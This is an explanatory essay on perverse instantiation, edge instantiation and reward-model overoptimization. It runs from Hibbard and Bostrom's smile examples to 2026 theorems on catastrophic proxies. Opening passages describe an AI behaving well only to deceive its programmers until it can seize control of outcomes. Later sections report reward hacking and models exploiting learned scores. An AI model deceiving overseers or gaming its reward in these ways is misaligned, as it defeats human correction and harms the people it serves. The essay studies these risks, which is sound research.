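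Yudkowsky also argued, in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, that the proposal would fail even if the AI's concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work well. Once it has its own advanced technology, he expects it to wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying the faces. A commenter added that an AI that wanted as many smiles as possible would care very little about the few it got from its programmers, and would behave well early on mainly to deceive them until it could make smiles in bulk.

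By then Hibbard had changed his design. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that machines keep learning to recognize happiness, with people's agreement as the reward, and then use the happiness they recognized to guide their behavior. Yudkowsky thought a similar problem remained, because the AI could mass-produce things that, by its own concepts, resembled programmers agreeing that this is happiness.

### Bostrom's paralysed faces and brain implants

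Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has versions of this story in which the humans are still present. He uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI satisfying its stated goal in a way its makers didn't intend. In one example, an AI with the goal "make us smile" paralyses people's facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies suggests that programmers who chose this goal might picture an AI telling funny jokes. If the goal is "make us happy", Bostrom's AI implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains.

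As the goal gets closer to what the programmers care about, it becomes harder to say the AI has got the concept wrong. A molecular smiley is hardly a smile, while a paralysed face is at least a human face with the right shape. A person with an implant might really feel great pleasure, and a hedonist who thought nothing else mattered would struggle to explain what had gone wrong. So a better definition of happiness might not prevent an outcome that most people would hate.

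### Edge instantiation step by step

Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that a strong search should be expected to find such results. The process starts when an AI learns a concept from typical examples. All the smiles in a training set might belong to living people with heads of roughly the same size, most of whom had a reason to smile. Nobody has to tell the AI that these features matter, because they hardly vary among the examples.

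The AI then gains options far beyond the examples. It can change faces directly or build objects that no one has ever photographed. Its concept still gives each of these a score, but nobody has checked whether people would agree with those scores.

Finally, the AI looks for the highest score. Yudkowsky credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with observing that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained features to extreme values. To get as many smiles as possible from a fixed amount of matter, the AI would make each smile as small as possible. If a thousand carbon atoms are enough for a recognizable smiley, the matter in one 70-kilogram adult would be enough for about 3.5 trillion trillion of them, whereas keeping that person alive and amused would produce only one smile at a time.

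An ambiguous word is more of a problem when an AI searches for the maximum. An AI that picked at random among everything that could count as a smile might pick something ordinary, but a maximizing AI favors whatever the training examples failed to rule out, if that scores higher.

Yudkowsky lists the argument's premises. One is that intelligence does not by itself make an AI pursue what people really meant. Another is that human values are complicated. If those values were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be the best one, however odd it looked. He calls edge instantiation a hypothesis, and thinks the problem is hard to patch but not impossible to solve.

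### Three attempted patches

An obvious response is to add a condition that forbids the bad result, but this can fail because the best remaining solution may also be extreme. Yudkowsky imagines a machine instructed to fill a cauldron, which floods the workshop because its score rises with every bucket. Its owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The machine builds helpers, moving less than 50 kilograms itself, and the helpers build more helpers and flood the workshop again.

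In June 2006, Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his proposal, in which the AI would recognize people and their emotions as accurately as any human. It would treat the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people, and would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. It would also model what makes each person happy in the long term. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That seems too dismissive, because the changes do address the molecular smileys and the killing of unhappy people. But they leave the AI free to alter living people, and it might meet every condition by putting electrodes in everyone's brain.

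In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) later accepted that his 2001 proposal could lead an AI to alter people so that they expressed more happiness. To prevent this, he proposes that the AI rate possible futures by how people as they are now would value them, rather than by how the same people would value them later, while living in them. An AI that maximizes the average of the later ratings can succeed by improving the world or by making people easier to please. If it maximizes the average of the present ratings, it gains nothing by changing people's later judgments.

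To estimate N, the AI would build a detailed model of each person and have the model explore a simulation of F and rate it. The AI would count only people alive when it starts work, so it would have no motive to create new people who were easier to satisfy.

This is a much better fix than banning one bad outcome, and it would probably rule out both paralysed faces and compulsory implants. But the modelled person explores only a short stretch of the future, within a time limit, so the highest-rated future could be one that seems wonderful on a brief visit. Hibbard also wants the AI to relearn people's values periodically, because he thinks it would be catastrophic for AI to keep serving values that humanity had outgrown. That is a good reason, but relearning means that people the AI has already influenced will eventually do the judging.

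Another approach is to cap the score. Suppose the cauldron machine scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. More water no longer helps, but the machine still maximizes its chance of scoring 1. If filling the cauldron normally succeeds with probability 0.999, and a swarm of helpers that keeps refilling it succeeds with probability 0.9999, the swarm has the higher expected score. By the same reasoning, an AI that only had to keep everyone reasonably happy might use implants, because ordinary moods are unreliable.

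This objection is weaker against an AI that cares only slightly about human welfare. The swarm adds 0.0009 to the expected score, which is worth having if the machine has no other use for the resources, but an AI with a tiny welfare term usually would. It might accept the ordinary risk of failure, though it would still prefer to reach the cap with the fewest resources.

The remaining patch is to have the AI accept any plan that is good enough, say with an expected score of at least 0.999, and stop looking for a better one. Yudkowsky points out that flooding the workshop is also good enough. If any stage of the AI's planning ranks plans by something else, such as how little disk space they take up, it might rank the flood first. The AI might also accept a plan to build a second AI that does maximize.

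An AI that cared slightly about human welfare would have other goals that mattered to it far more, and it would use those to choose among the plans that were good enough for people. What happened to people would depend on how wide a range of human lives it counted as good enough. Yudkowsky thinks a real solution would need an AI that cares about everything people value, or one with firm limits on its optimization or its impact.

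### How edge instantiation differs from extremal Goodhart

Edge instantiation is the tendency of a score's maximum to lie among extreme cases. Extremal Goodhart explains why a score that agreed with some other goal in ordinary cases stops agreeing with it in those extreme cases.

Maximizing a measure can produce an extreme result even when the measure is the real goal. Someone who only wants as many smiley faces as possible from a block of metal will get extremely small ones and be pleased with them. A measure can also stop tracking its target well before it reaches its maximum. For example, Robert Wadlow was too tall for basketball, though he was not the tallest man biology could produce.

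The argument about a small welfare term uses both ideas. Edge instantiation is a reason to expect a powerful AI to move people away from ordinary human lives, and extremal Goodhart is a reason to doubt that their new lives would be good.

### Would a superintelligence notice that the result was absurd?

In Hibbard's and Bostrom's examples, someone gave the AI a goal and meant something by it, so it is natural to say the AI got the goal wrong. An AI that acts on its own standard of welfare has no instruction to misread, so it fails only by human values. Yudkowsky told Hibbard in 2006 that people tend to judge how stupid something is by how far it is from their own goals.

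Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, rejected this family of scenarios in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny is an AI that tries to make people happy by putting them all on a dopamine drip, even though they beg it not to. Loosemore argued that such an AI would know that its plan contradicted almost everything people believe about happiness. If it trusted its own reasoning despite so much contrary evidence, he said, it would make equally absurd mistakes about everything else and never become intelligent enough to be dangerous. He thought a workable AI would understand happiness through a huge number of weak constraints, so it would not count a plan that violated thousands of them as making people happy.

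Bostrom replies to this kind of objection that the AI may understand what its programmers meant. But its final goal is happiness as they defined it in the code, and it cares about their intentions only when knowing them is useful. Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, traces the point to David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Nobody could work out what an agent wants from its beliefs about the world alone. Similarly, a historian can know exactly what a medieval monastery forbade without feeling any need to obey.

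This answers Loosemore if the AI's goal is already narrow, because its plan then involves no factual mistake. It does not explain why a very intelligent AI would have so narrow a goal. Bostrom imagines programmers writing a definition once, which then stays fixed while the AI's understanding improves. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that nobody can specify a complex goal in advance. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or 20-nanometre clips that could never hold paper. Petersen thinks the AI would have to work out what its goal meant by making its goals and beliefs fit together, and that this reasoning could bring in ethical considerations. He doesn't think consistency is obviously enough to make the AI ethical, and mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly consistent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.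 Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, also disputes Bostrom's view that ethical behavior is especially difficult to implement.

The reply to Loosemore is also little help in predicting what present-day training would produce. A language model learns what people mean by happiness in the same network that holds whatever goals it has. It might come to care about happiness in roughly the human sense, or about some cruder feature that correlated with happiness during training. Understanding happiness is different from caring about it, but that difference doesn't tell us which outcome is more likely.

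If the AI cared about happiness in roughly the human sense, Loosemore's many constraints would give people some protection, because a plan would have to satisfy most of them. But the AI would have learned those constraints from ordinary lives too, and a strong search might find a strange outcome that satisfied them all. Researchers can test a small version of this by training one network to score outputs as people would, then optimizing a second network to get high scores from the first.

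## Language models trained hard against a learned score

A network that scores outputs as people would is called a *reward model*. To build one, developers show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then take a language model, alter it so that it outputs a single number instead of text, and train it to predict those choices. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is usually

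1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a predicted chance of about 73 per cent of being preferred, and a three-point lead raises that to about 95 per cent. After training, the reward model can score any number of answers that nobody has read.

Developers optimize for the score in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, they adjust the model over many small steps so that it writes higher-scoring answers. In both methods, the score is a proxy for human judgment, and the developers decide how hard to optimize for it.

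### A model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the optimization gets stronger. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

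They measured optimization by how far it had moved the language model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If Q(x) is the original probability of an answer x and P(x) is its probability after optimization, the KL divergence is the sum over all answers of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as originally unlikely answers become more probable. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

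Let d be the square root of this divergence, and let R be the average gold score, with the original model's average set to zero. Two simple curves fitted the results:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast optimization improves the answers at first, and β how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), returns to zero at d = α/β, and is negative after that.

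If α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are made-up values, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. It falls to 0.75 with 22,000 answers and to zero with 24 million, at which point the selected answers are no better than the first one the model wrote. The proxy score keeps rising, because picking the top scorer from a larger pool can't lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

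One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, the one it scored highest was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

The best of 30,000 answers was about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The proxy gave it 0.95 and the gold model gave it 0.55, which is higher than the gold model's score for the sponge answer. Single prompts are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. But most people would say the answer is a sponge, so the gold model also makes errors. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. It also did not involve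 anyone's welfare, since a low gold score only meant a bad answer. The experiment is evidence about what happens when something optimizes a learned score, and applying it to human welfare is an analogy.

### Why the gold score falls

Regressional Goodhart, in which the proxy score is the gold score plus random noise, can't explain the fall. If the gold score and the noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution with an average of zero, an answer with proxy score u has an expected gold score of

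u × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the gold score rises half as fast as the proxy score, but it never falls.

Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart causes most of the fall, as optimization pushes the language model towards answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. Optimization will then produce very long answers to questions that need a short one. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments.

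This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They ruled out the simplest kind of noise but did not trace the fall to particular features of the answers. They also thought their language models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### Errors with heavy tails

To keep the language model close to the original and prevent overoptimization, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward based on the KL divergence between the two models. In Gao's experiments, the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence and worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers suspected that this depended on their settings. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) whether such a penalty is reliable even in theory.

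They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the error. The result depends on the tail of the error, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's proofs. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, a heavy tail. Errors above a million then occur once in 10^18 answers. If the language model is altered to give such an answer once in 10,000 times and otherwise behave as before, the average proxy score rises by about 100 or more, but the KL divergence is only about 0.003. With rarer answers that have even larger errors, the average score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero. With a light tail of e^−t, the original change would produce a divergence of about 100, and the penalty would rule it out.

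True value hardly changes, because the model nearly always behaves as it did before. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, but the name overstates the result, which is that optimization leaves the model no better than when it started.

The outlook is much better if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty enough makes expected true value arbitrarily high, even though the proxy is flawed.

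To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. When they searched for text that the larger model would score as highly as possible, the best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. But this text was so improbable that producing it one time in a hundred would require a divergence of more than 13 and raise the average score by about 0.02. This is good evidence against an easy exploit, but they could search only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible texts of that length.

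If the errors are light-tailed, the fall in Gao's gold scores needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were not independent of true value. In their example, true value follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exactly right about every answer whose value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. Inside that range, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. Although the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, the very highest scores nearly all belong to mediocre answers with large positive noise. As the threshold for selection rises, the expected true value of the selected answers goes to zero.

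Errors in a standard of welfare would probably depend on true welfare too. If an AI's standard overrates pleasure and underrates freedom, its largest errors will be about people with a great deal of pleasure and very little freedom. Even if the errors had light tails, an AI searching for the highest score would favor outcomes with such people, and it would make them worse off by the measure they care about.

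A better penalty might help developers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that replacing KL divergence with a related measure, Rényi divergence, rules out unlimited proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. But an AI acting on its own standard of welfare would have no developer to impose a penalty. It would stay close to ordinary human life only if, like a quantilizer, it had its own reason to.

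### The argument from better concepts

An optimist could say that all this concerns small, crude reward models, and that a superintelligence would have learned what welfare is from everything people have written about it. Its concept would then include friendship and freedom as well as pleasure, along with thousands of details that no philosopher has listed. Loosemore's weak constraints and Hibbard's accurate recognizer both rest on this hope. On this view, people would recognize even the highest-scoring life as good.

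The results of Gao and colleagues support this argument. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly and roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In the best-of-n curve, halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. With the made-up values above, the peak would move from the best of 150 answers to the best of 24 million. In the curve for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and halving β usually more than doubles its distance from the start.

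If β kept decreasing this way, it would eventually reach zero, and the gold model's score would not fall at all. The data can't show whether that happens. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, shared its design and learned from its labels, so it may have picked up some of the gold model's mistakes. It would then look more robust than if people judged the answers.

As long as β is above zero, both curves eventually turn down, so the outcome depends on how far the optimizer can go. Best-of-n selection is weak because it can only choose among answers the original model writes. Reinforcement learning can go further because each step builds on the last. Gao and colleagues found that d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, although the same d did less damage than in best-of-n selection. An AI that could redesign nervous systems would be more like reinforcement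 learning, but could go much further. A better concept of welfare therefore helps only if it improves quickly enough to keep up with the AI's abilities.

Few experiments bear on that race. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects the published trends, which are mixed. Larger reward models lead to higher gold scores, but more capable agents often exploit a flawed reward more, ending with a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. Most of the comparisons listed involve only two to five model sizes.

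*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports one of the larger recent tests, on creative writing. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and had learned from votes on Reddit stories. The proxies, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, compared pairs of stories and picked the better one. Larger proxies generally produced better writers by the gold model's standard, even when the proxy was larger than the model it was training.

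The size of the model being trained also mattered in Raychev's experiment, although Gao and colleagues had found that gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance for language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. With one type of proxy, Raychev's 8-billion-parameter model peaked after about 130 training steps and the 4-billion-parameter model after about 320, while the two smaller models were still near their best when the run ended around step 460. The larger models may have exploited the proxy's weaknesses sooner, though the researchers did not establish the cause.

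More accurate proxies were often worse to train against, which is a more troubling result for the hopeful argument. Proxies that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict agreed with the gold model more often on ordinary pairs of stories than proxies that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writers trained against the reasoning proxies peaked at a lower quality. The two types of proxy were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. Within one type, a proxy that agreed with the gold model 79.2 per cent of the time trained a better writer than a later version that agreed 82.3 per cent of the time.

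An AI could classify ordinary lives almost perfectly and still have a concept of welfare that fails under optimization. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result depends on how accurate the learned score is among the very best responses. For welfare, the equivalent would be lives better than anyone has ever lived, and no human could supply reliable examples of them.

The gold scores in Raychev's study also warrant some caution. In one run with high gold scores, 94 per cent of the stories opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different, much larger model compare the best stories from the two types of proxy, it chose the type that the gold model had scored higher in only 42 of 80 cases.

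More examples improve a concept slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of labelled comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached before more selection stopped helping. This score rose linearly with the square root of log M. Increasing M five-hundredfold, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by only 40 per cent, and doubling it from there would take about 8 × 10^21 comparisons. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but faster growth fitted much worse. This limit applies to the way developers now teach models what people prefer, but it may not apply to a superintelligence, which would have other ways to learn about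 people than reading pairwise comparisons.

Today's reward models are still easy to exploit. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found gibberish that a top-ranked reward model scored at 43.8 on average, while it scored GPT-5's answers at 17.5. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and one that exploits a known weakness. On average, the models preferred the good answer in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, and the largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and a better-designed reward each reduced exploitation, but the best combination still had a reward-hacking rate of 11.9 per cent. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization also persists in methods that train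 on preferences without a separate reward model.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked directly at what a learned concept of value ranks highest. They used ten reward models to score every word and word fragment in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One model's highest-scoring answers included "LOVE" and "felicity", while another model ranked "freedom" first. These sensible answers count in favour of the hopeful view.

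The researchers then had the models rank about 7,500 things, people and concepts from a website where volunteers compare them in pairs. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The volunteers, who were not a representative sample, ranked the universe first, while the models ranked it about 320th on average. All ten models had done well on the same public benchmark, so models that perform similarly on ordinary examples can still differ in what they rank highest.

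The answers became stranger when Christian and colleagues let a search program assemble longer ones. Many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical. One praised authentic love and continued, "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" The concept of love is still recognizable, but nobody would choose this as the best possible answer. Twenty words already allow enough combinations for nonsense to score near the top, which is much less likely with a single word. An AI that could rearrange brains and bodies would have vastly more options.

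None of these studies found a learned score that could be optimized indefinitely without harm. Larger reward models and better training delay the harm, sometimes considerably, but nobody has measured how much they would help with systems much more capable than today's. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives some theoretical reason for pessimism. It proves, for a simplified model, that a sufficiently capable agent causes catastrophe unless its proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal.

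## A 2026 proof that nearly correct values can have ruinous maxima

Reward models agree with people about most ordinary answers but still give top scores to some bad ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematically how strict a test of an AI's values must be to exclude every AI whose favourite outcome is terrible for people. In the paper's model, researchers train an AI, check that its values are close enough to human values, and then let it optimize the world.

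### Optimizers and catastrophic proxies

For each possible state of the world x, let f(x) be its value to humans and g(x) its value to the AI. An optimizer, as Cross and colleagues define it, is any process that takes the AI's values g, a starting set of probabilities for the states, and a power k, and returns new probabilities. The power k puts a number on optimization strength. An optimizer has to meet three conditions:

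- When k is zero, the probabilities stay as they were.
- Raising k never lowers the average of g.
- As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its maximum.

One optimizer of this kind, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kg(x)) and rescales the results to add up to one.

A catastrophic proxy is a g that passes the researchers' check but, from every starting point and under every optimizer, drives the average of f down to its lowest possible level as k grows. In a milder version, the average of f only has to end at or below some level η. The definition is strict enough to exclude the values of an AI with two favourite states, one wonderful and one terrible, because some optimizer would settle on the wonderful one.

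### Four settings of a railway junction

The simplest check limits how often the AI and the humans disagree. Suppose there are N possible states, both sides score them from 0 to 1, and the AI passes if its score differs from the human score in at most a share β of the states. Suppose also that people don't value all states equally and give none a perfect score. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can then pass whenever β is at least 1/N. Disagreement on a single state is already a share of 1/N, so only a check that demands complete agreement keeps out every catastrophic proxy.

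In the paper's example, an AI controls two switches where two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight on. Turning either train wastes time, and if both turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to humans | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

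The AI is exactly right about three of the four settings. If all four are initially equally likely, a Boltzmann optimizer with these values raises the chance of a crash from 25 per cent to 31 per cent at k = 1, 70 per cent at k = 10 and 99 per cent at k = 50.

One mistake in four is a lot, but the share shrinks quickly with more switches. Twenty switches have just over a million settings, and an AI could score all but one of them perfectly and still prefer the crash.

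The result is less bleak if people regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy must then mark down every perfect state, since the AI could otherwise choose one of them, and mark up the worst state. If 99 states out of 1,000 are perfect, the proxy needs at least 100 errors, so a check that allows errors in fewer than 10 per cent of states would reject it. This version of the theorem assumes that people use at least three different scores. People who regard many different futures as perfect therefore have more protection from an AI's mistakes than people with a single ideal.

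### A thin spike

Real situations vary continuously, so Cross and colleagues also model a world described by n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed set of atoms in a box. Both f and g change smoothly from state to state, and each reaches 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere else. The researchers accept the AI if the probability that f and g differ by more than α in a randomly sampled state is less than β. Some catastrophic proxy passes this test however small they make α and β.

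The proof constructs such a case. In a world described by a single number, sampled evenly, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, it starts with the human values, raises everything below 0.05 to 0.05 and lowers everything above 0.95 to 0.95. No score moves by more than 0.05, which the check ignores. The proof then adds a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the state people like least, so the AI gives that state its highest score. A matching dip to 0 elsewhere keeps g on the full scale. If the spike and the dip each reach 0.0002 to either side, together they cover 0.08 per cent of the world, within the 0.1 per cent that the researchers allow.

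A thousand random checks would have about a 45 per cent chance of missing both the spike and the dip. A weak optimizer would probably miss the spike too. One that examined 100 random states would have about one chance in 500 of landing high enough on the spike to beat everything else, but one that examined a million would almost certainly succeed. This is a very pure case of extremal Goodhart, because the AI's values look excellent until the search is thorough enough to find the exception.

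### The right goods at the wrong exchange rates

The most worrying of the theorems is one that doesn't require a spike in the AI's values, since no plausible kind of training would put a spike exactly on the worst state. It treats human value as a combination of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, where more of any attribute is better if the others stay the same. The AI cares about the same attributes and also wants more of each. It differs from people only in how much of one it would give up for another.

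The frontier consists of the physically possible combinations of attributes in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Cross and colleagues prove that some AI of this kind will produce an outcome worth η or less to people if and only if at least one point on the frontier is worth η or less to them. In their example, an AI runs a restaurant and cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, cheaper ingredients mean more meals and less satisfaction. Some AIs that value both will serve as many meals as they can and leave satisfaction at zero.

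The same thing can happen with welfare. In an invented example, an AI has 100 points to divide between people's pleasure, P, and their self-direction, S, meaning how far they run their own lives. Each must get at least one point. People judge the result by √(PS), so a lot of one can't easily make up for a lack of the other. They would choose 50 points of each, which they value at 50.

| What the AI maximizes | Pleasure | Self-direction | Value to people |
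|---|---|---|---|
| ln P + ln S | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 ln P + ln S | 75 | 25 | 43 |
| 99 ln P + ln S | 99 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.01 P + S | 99 | 1 | 10 |

The AI in the last row values self-direction almost as much as pleasure. But it trades them at a fixed rate and gains 0.01 for every point it moves from self-direction to pleasure, so it moves all the points it can. If the AI valued each additional point of a good less, as in the logarithmic rows, it would have to overrate pleasure 99-fold to do the same damage. If it overrated pleasure threefold, people would lose only about seven points. So whether a small mistake about the relative value of goods is ruinous depends heavily on the shape of the AI's preferences, which the theorem doesn't specify.

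Caring about all the right attributes gives people some protection. None of these AIs would choose one point of each, the worst possible combination, because they would always want to raise both. Cross and colleagues show that such an AI can reach the worst outcome only if the set of possibilities has an odd shape, which they describe as possible but unnatural.

The problem would also disappear if a single arrangement gave people both the most pleasure and the most self-direction. The two often go together in ordinary life because most people dislike taking orders. But an AI that could produce pleasure directly would not need freedom as a means to it, and the space and resources that free people take up could be used to produce more pleasure. Having more resources would ease the conflict only if the AI thought some amount of pleasure was enough.

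### When a value is missing altogether

An earlier model covers an AI that ignores self-direction entirely. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume that people care about a number of attributes, that limited resources force trade-offs among all of them, and that the AI's goal mentions only some. They prove that if the AI's optimization settles anywhere, it settles where every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could improve its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to raise one its goal mentions, so the optimization would not have settled.

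Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the last two are hard to measure, so they reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. An optimizer rewarded only for revenue and engagement raises both to about 7.1 and leaves the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, the total of all four attributes rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, and for every pair of rewarded attributes it ended below where it began.

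In the welfare example, an AI that maximized any increasing function of P alone would leave self-direction at one point. Diminishing returns would not help, because the AI would have no second good to pursue.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that optimization can eventually make things worse than any given level. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks this result misses what is wrong with proxies. It applies only if some attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, and in practice it may not be able to. In Neth's example, people care about the sum of happiness and beauty, but an AI maximizes happiness alone and ends with a total of about 4.25. That is a loss if people began with 3 of each, but a small gain if they began with 2 of each. The theorem's condition also excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can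 get, although proxies can clearly fail on those views too.

Neth suggests a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the AI ignores is above its minimum today and every possible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, full optimization leaves people worse off than they are now. Self-direction seems to meet the condition for anyone who would refuse a life of bliss under total control, though it doesn't for a committed hedonist, who might welcome such a life.

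Neth also objected that the model covers only goals that leave something out, when a goal can instead include everything but weigh it wrongly. The theorem about exchange rates covers this second case.

### Possible is not the same as likely

The researchers acknowledge that they have "only shown the existence of catastrophic proxies." None of Cross's theorems establishes how often training would produce one. Estimating that would require knowing how likely training is to lead to each possible set of values. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, so it would be natural to start by treating simpler values as more probable. But how simple a set of values is depends on the language used to describe it, and a suitable choice of language can make any particular set as probable or improbable as you like. A useful estimate would require knowing which descriptions count as simple for a real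 training process, which nobody knows yet.

Cross and colleagues call the spiked proxy unnatural. They expect that if the researchers' check is strict, the most natural value functions that pass it will be well aligned with people. The essay *But exactly how complex and fragile* supports this view by comparing learned values to learned faces. A machine-learning system's idea of a face is imperfect, but it usually looks very much like a face. The essay suggests that learned values would similarly be much closer to human values than anything a person could write down. Writers on this subject often imagine a programmer who forgets a whole value, such as consciousness, which is more like describing a face and forgetting the nostrils.

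The comparison is fair for the faces such a system usually produces. It is less reassuring about the face the system would score highest among all possible images, which is the one that matters for a maximizer. The falling gold scores in experiments with reward models show that training produces errors an optimizer can exploit. Even so, a bad answer to a riddle is far from the worst possible answer. Mistaken exchange rates seem a much more ordinary error than a spike, because people themselves disagree about how much comfort a given amount of freedom is worth.

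Joe Carlsmith sets out the general argument in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), which contrasts a "True Utility Function" with a "Slightly-Wrong" one. By the logic of extremal Goodhart, the two stop being correlated in an extreme search. You should then expect the state with the highest Slightly-Wrong score to have the average True score of a state picked at random. If you think a random arrangement of matter is worthless, you should expect a worthless result.

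Carlsmith says that this argument doesn't conclusively show that values must be exactly right. It doesn't explain when and why similar values lead to very different outcomes when maximized, and it applies to humans too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree on a great deal, but with unlimited power one group would aim for universal bliss and the other for an empty universe. Two classical utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure might fill the universe with different kinds of hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources, and each would see the other's as a waste. Taken strictly, the argument means that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even trust themselves after a book has slightly changed their values.

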